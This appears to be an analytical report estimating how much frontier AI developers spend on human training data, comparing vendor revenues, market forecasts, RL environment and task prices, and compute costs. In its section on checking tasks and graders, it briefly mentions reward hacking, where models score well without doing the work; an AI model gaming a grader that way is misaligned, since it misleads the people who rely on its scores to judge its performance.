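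虎嗅网 puts China's core budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million, which makes the $500 million figure look high. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes a lot of simple labelling, but neither source gives a breakdown. In any case, the $500 million is already part of American vendors' revenue, so adding it to that revenue would count it twice.

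Chinese vendors are still small despite their high valuations. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes one that reached that valuation on $30 million of orders. 虎嗅网 reports that some vendors less than a year old are valued at $2–2.5 billion because investors expect sales to rise sharply in 2027. It also reports that companies in the Chinese industry have counted betting turnover as revenue, so even their modest sales figures may be overstated.

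### Adding up the vendors

The most recent year with figures for several large vendors is 2024. Scale took in about $870 million, Surge $1.0–1.2 billion, Turing $300 million and Invisible $134 million, for a total of $2.3–2.5 billion.

This total leaves out some spending. Appen's $234 million would raise it to between $2.5 and $2.7 billion. Mercor would add very little, since Sacra puts its run rate at only $35 million at the end of that year. Handshake had not yet entered the business. The total also omits Snorkel, smaller vendors, most Chinese vendors and the people whom AI developers hire directly. Spending on direct hires could be large, but it would not appear in any vendor's accounts.

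The total also includes revenue unrelated to training frontier models, such as Scale's sales of applications to companies and governments and the other work of Turing and Invisible. None of the three publishes the split. If a quarter of Scale's revenue and half of the other two companies' came from such work, the total would fall by about $435 million, to $1.9–2.1 billion. Vendors may also hire workers through one another, so the total may count some payments twice.

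Revenue also does not measure how much data developers received. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). A dollar spent at Surge bought between a fifth and a half as much work as a dollar at Scale, although buyers presumably thought the work was better. When customers move to more expensive vendors, the market grows even if the number of completed tasks stays the same.

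The best-known estimate for 2026 is much higher. Will DePue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July that data spending across vendors was already about $7 billion a year, excluding developers' internal work. *A Stargate for Data*, his essay, gives no breakdown or source for the figure. It also repeats a rumour that Mercor was "doing $2 billion in revenue". The $2 billion was Mercor's run rate, so the $7 billion may also be partly a sum of run rates.

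Other figures make $7 billion plausible on that basis. Mercor's $2 billion and Handshake's $1 billion are rates from 2026. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue, Scale's 2025 data sales (at most about $800 million), and the 2024 figures for Turing and Invisible brings the total to between $5.2 and $5.4 billion. Growth at Surge, Turing and Invisible since 2024, along with vendors missing from the list, could account for much of the rest. The $7 billion figure is probably too high as a measure of what customers paid over the previous twelve months, since Mercor's run rate alone exceeded its twelve-month revenue by more than $1 billion.

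### Why market-research forecasts are lower

Estimates from market research firms differ considerably. Grand View Research put the market for "data collection and labeling" at $3.77 billion in 2024 and forecast $17.1 billion for 2030, which is growth of about 28% a year. Its separate report on "AI training datasets" gave $2.6 billion for 2024 and $8.6 billion for 2030, or about 22% a year.

The two forecasts differ mostly because they define the market differently. One covers collection and labelling services, which include work such as marking pedestrians in video for carmakers or tumours in medical scans. The other covers training datasets, which are products and may not involve any new human work. Both reports cover buyers in many industries, and neither separates out the companies that build frontier models. The vendor total for 2024 is close to the dataset figure, but it counts different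 things, so the match is little evidence that either is right.

Both forecasts now look too low for human preference and expert data. Mercor and Handshake had a combined run rate of around $4 billion in 2026, almost half of what the dataset report forecasts for the entire world in 2030. A forecast based on years of steady labelling work would have missed this, because most of the two companies' growth came after 2024.

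### Could spending pass $100 billion a year by 2030?

DePue expects AI developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He argues that they have nearly used up the good free text on the internet and will have to pay for what remains in private archives and experts' heads. He also thinks data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may be worth little when the model is weak, but a great deal when it lets the model do all of a job rather than 99% of it.

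Spending would have to grow 14.3-fold to go from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030. That requires growth of about 94% every year, with spending reaching $13.6 billion in 2027, $26 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029. DePue also writes that growth of more than tenfold by 2030 is quite reasonable, but tenfold growth would bring spending to only $70 billion.

If the estimates are comparable, spending grew from $2.3–2.5 billion in 2024 to $7 billion in 2026, or 67% to 74% a year, which is slower than the 94% rate. Four more years at that pace would bring spending to $55–65 billion in 2030. That may be too high, because some of the apparent growth comes from DePue's 2026 figure covering more vendors than the 2024 total.

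DePue's forecast also includes licences for existing private datasets and projects such as Anthropic's scanning of books, so developers could spend $100 billion on data but much less than that on paying people to produce it. He acknowledges that more data-efficient training methods are possible but considers them too unpredictable to plan around. AI feedback is already far cheaper than human labels for simple comparisons, so fast growth in spending on human data depends on tasks that models cannot yet judge well.

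Mercor's plans don't fit easily with his forecast either. The company told investors that foundation model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to AI start-ups and large corporations. In June 2026 it was selling to those developers at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year, or 26% of DePue's $7 billion figure for the market. If it kept that share of a $100 billion market in 2030, developers would pay Mercor $26 billion, and its total revenue would have to exceed $78 billion for them to provide less than a third. Mercor could lose much of its share to rivals, but investors who valued the company at $20 billion in November were hardly expecting sales that large.

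## How much do frontier developers spend on human data, and what share of training cost is it?

Vendors' revenue includes payments from all their customers, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends. Most figures for a single developer's budget come from leaks, interviews and investors' estimates.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets

OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in one year, with annual spending falling to $200 million towards the end of the decade. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives these figures, citing internal documents seen by The Information. The forecast probably dates from 2024. PC Gamer puts OpenAI's estimated 2025 revenue at $4 billion, but leaked accounts described by TechSpot show $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, so the estimate fits the earlier year. Training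 data can also include licences for existing text, in which case spending on human data would be less than $500 million.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have cut back later. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that it was outspending Anthropic and many other developers on data. It was also building its own human data team to avoid paying vendors' margins, so its payments to vendors could fall while its spending on people rose. Kourabi and Patel's estimates need some caution, because they put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while Scale's own documents gave about $870 million.

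The best-known figure for Anthropic covers only RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on them during the following year. In January 2026 the investor Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on them, an amount likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20–90 million, that growth would bring spending to $60–450 million, less than half of $1 billion.

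The two figures may cover different purchases. Wing VC counted vendors that focus on coding and computer use, while the $1 billion could also include environments from general vendors such as Surge and Mercor, or the cost of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also may not have spent the full amount it discussed, so Wing VC's estimate is the better guide to 2025, and $1 billion is closer to an upper limit for the year that followed.

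### What an RL environment costs

A copy of a website for training AI models costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. Vendors hire overseas developers to imitate the interface of a site such as DoorDash, and models then practise on the copy. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, but even 500 would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. More convincing copies of complicated products cost much more. One of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed at environment start-ups and AI developers mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of something like Slack.

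The developer also needs tasks for the environment, each with an instruction and a grader. Several interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software engineering tasks reaching $20,000. Since one copied application can hold hundreds of tasks, the tasks often cost more than the application. For example, a $20,000 website with 300 tasks at $500 each costs $170,000 in total, and the tasks account for 88% of that. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

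Part of that money pays for checking tasks and graders. In a common form of RL, the model makes many attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in their scores. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, it learns nothing. Interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Graders also need repeated revision because models find ways to score well without doing the work, a problem called reward hacking. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality was hard.

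$1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Software can build such tasks with very little human labour. It collects changes that programmers have made to public code, then keeps those where at least one test fails before the change and passes after it. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that reduced 450,000 proposed changes to 21,336 usable tasks this way. The number of tasks in a training run is therefore a poor measure of what the developer paid people.

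### Should a task cost as much as the compute spent on it?

Developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted in August 2025. Their argument starts from the cost of training on one task. They expected an attempt to use about 500,000 tokens within a year, up from 100,000, and valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs:

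500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400. A carelessly made task that cost $100 would waste much of that money.

Their company, Mechanize, sells software engineering tasks to AI developers, so it would benefit if buyers accepted the argument. The comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Good tyres are worth buying for a Ferrari, but they cost a small fraction of the car's price. A developer should pay for better tasks as long as another dollar spent on quality improves the model more than another dollar spent on compute. That might stop being true at $2,400 a task or at $240.

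The compute estimate may also be too high. Customers' prices include a markup, possibly threefold, and many training tasks are short. A lower estimate is $0.10 to $1 per attempt, or $10 to $1,000 per task for 100 to 1,000 attempts. On this view, spending on environments will be closer to a tenth of spending on the compute used to train on them, because developers can buy compute from an established industry but can't expand the supply of good tasks nearly as fast.

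Task prices from the interviews mostly fall below Mechanize's prediction. If the compute for a task costs $2,400, a task price of $200 is 8% of the combined cost, and a price of $2,000 is 45%. If the compute actually costs $800, those shares rise to 20% and 71%. Human data could therefore be a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning on expensive tasks, even if it is a small part of a developer's research budget, which also covers pretraining and experiments.

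### Human data compared with compute

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang make the strongest published claim for data's share, that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of large data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided it by the compute cost of the final training runs that produced leading models released that year. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

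The data total covers more than the compute total. Vendors' revenue includes data for experiments, for unreleased models and for customers who don't build frontier models. Zhu and Kang left out compute for experiments, failed runs and every model they didn't select. Final-run compute is a reasonable measure of what it costs to train a model once the developer knows how, but the matching data cost would be for the data used in that model, not everything the industry bought in a year.

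Adding just GPT-4.5 to the compute total could lower the ratio a great deal. If the vendor total was close to the $2.3–2.5 billion that Scale, Surge, Turing and Invisible took in during 2024, a ratio of 3.1 implies $740–810 million of compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Adding a middle value of $400 million would lower the ratio to about 2.

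Human data's share of training cost depends heavily on whether that cost includes all of a developer's R&D compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research bill, because OpenAI spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and raises the total from $4 billion to $5 billion. The reported figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

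| Spending on data | Cost of computing | Data ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|
| Large vendors' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of selected models, 2024 (Zhu and Kang) | 310% |
| Revenue of Scale, Surge, Turing and Invisible, 2024: $2.3–2.5 billion | OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024: $4–5 billion | 46–63% |
| OpenAI's training data forecast, probably for 2024: $500 million | OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024: $4–5 billion | 10–13% |
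| RL environment budget Anthropic discussed in September 2025: $1 billion | All Anthropic's compute, July 2025 to June 2026: about $13.9 billion | 7% |
| Mercor's sales to all model developers, first half of 2026: $559 million | All Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026: $8.945 billion | 6% |

Even if OpenAI had bought everything those four vendors sold in 2024, it would still have spent more on R&D compute. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI also paid for computing, so the share for the whole industry was lower. OpenAI's own forecast of $500 million allows a fairer comparison, because both amounts belong to the same company. It equals 6% of OpenAI's total R&D spending in 2024, which TechSpot gives as $7.81 billion. R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Data spending would have had to reach about $1.2 billion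 to keep the same share.

Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew only 1.3-fold. If the 2024 total was $2.3–2.5 billion, vendors would have taken in $26–28 million in 2023. Scale alone must have earned more than that, because its roughly $650 million of revenue from 2016 to 2023 averages $81 million a year, and a growing company earns more than its average in its latest year.

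They attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. Mercor's run rate was only about $35 million at the end of 2024, so it could hardly have driven growth in the vendors' total. But it could easily have driven an average of their separate growth rates, because a company that starts near zero can grow several-hundredfold. If they calculated the figure that way, it measures one start-up's growth rather than the growth in developers' spending.

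Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per sample in both of their case studies. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples in reinforcement learning and $500,000 of compute. At the assumed price, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. Zhu and Kang note that this applies only if people labelled the samples, and they have no record of what MiniMax paid. Data and compute would cost the same at $3.57 a sample. The second case, SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which they estimate would cost $60,000. Pretraining a language model costs far more than $360, so this ratio compares data with the compute for one late stage of training.

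### What the 2026 accounts add

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives a much better figure for compute than earlier leaks did. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Deutscher's *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (2026) covers an earlier draft, leaked in September. It reports that computing accounted for over 91% of the $8 billion operating loss for 2025, which implies about $7.3 billion. Subtracting the first half of 2025 and adding the first half of 2026 gives the $13.9 billion in the table, which covers the twelve months through June 2026.

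Mercor received $559 million from model developers in the same half-year. Anthropic paid only part of that, so it spent less than 6% as much on Mercor as on compute. This limit excludes Anthropic's other spending on human data. The compute figure also includes the cost of serving customers. If that was half the total, the $559 million would equal 12.5% of the compute spending left for R&D.

A broader estimate, which needs more assumptions, compares spending across all vendors with the R&D compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. DePue put the vendor spending at $7 billion a year in July 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026, roughly double the previous year's. Anthropic was spending $17.9 billion a year on compute in the first half of 2026. If half of that was for R&D, the two companies' R&D compute would total about $28 billion a year, and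 vendor spending would equal 25% of it. Including the compute of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would lower the share. So would replacing DePue's figure with vendors' actual revenue, which is probably lower. Including data made by developers' own staff would raise the share, but that work would have to be very expensive for human data to cost more than compute.

### Would progress slow if developers paid for less data?

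Human data could limit progress even as a small share of the budget. This follows from DePue's argument that free text is running out, and Zhu and Kang also expect human data to become the bottleneck. The opposing view is that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on people who make or label individual pieces of data at about $100 million a year.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the text used in pretraining. Developers took most of that text without paying its writers, so the estimate is relevant to what writers might be owed but shouldn't be counted as part of what developers actually spend on data.

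There are several reasons to think a cap would do limited harm. Developers spend much more on researchers and experiments than on annotators. Anthropic's stock-based pay alone came to $2.2 billion for about 5,300 employees in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That is almost four times what Mercor received from all model developers, although many of Anthropic's employees are not researchers. Some research also improves data without buying more of it, for example by finding a better way to filter web pages. AI models can also now write many of the tasks and check many of the answers.

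Training on one subject can also improve a model in another. Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security experts as annotators, yet its models keep improving in both fields. This evidence is weaker because vendors advertise for mathematicians and usually keep their customers' names secret.

A simple model estimates how much a cap on human data spending would slow progress. It assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to *D*^α × *R*^(1−α), where *D* is spending on human data and *R* is all other R&D spending. A developer that divides its R&D budget optimally spends a fraction α of it on data. For OpenAI, $500 million out of $7.81 billion gives an α of about 0.064. Cutting *D* to $100 million, with *R* unchanged, multiplies the rate of progress by (1/5)^0.064, or about 0.90, a 10% slowdown. For that cut to slow progress by 25%, the optimal share for data would have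 to be about 18% of the R&D budget.

The formula assumes that researchers, compute and AI-generated data can partly make up for missing human data. If they couldn't, cutting data by four fifths could slow progress by as much as four fifths, however little the data cost. DePue's argument therefore depends on human data being hard to replace, and how hard it is varies by field. In coding, developers can use tasks extracted from old projects instead. Office work has no such archive, and in early 2026 people still wrote most grading rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel.

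OpenAI's recent history supports the importance of post-training but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from compute. Kourabi and Patel write that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its improvements came from post-training. During that time it bought large amounts of data, but it also greatly increased the compute for reinforcement learning. A cap on data spending would probably have slowed its progress less in coding than in office work, where it had fewer substitutes for experts.
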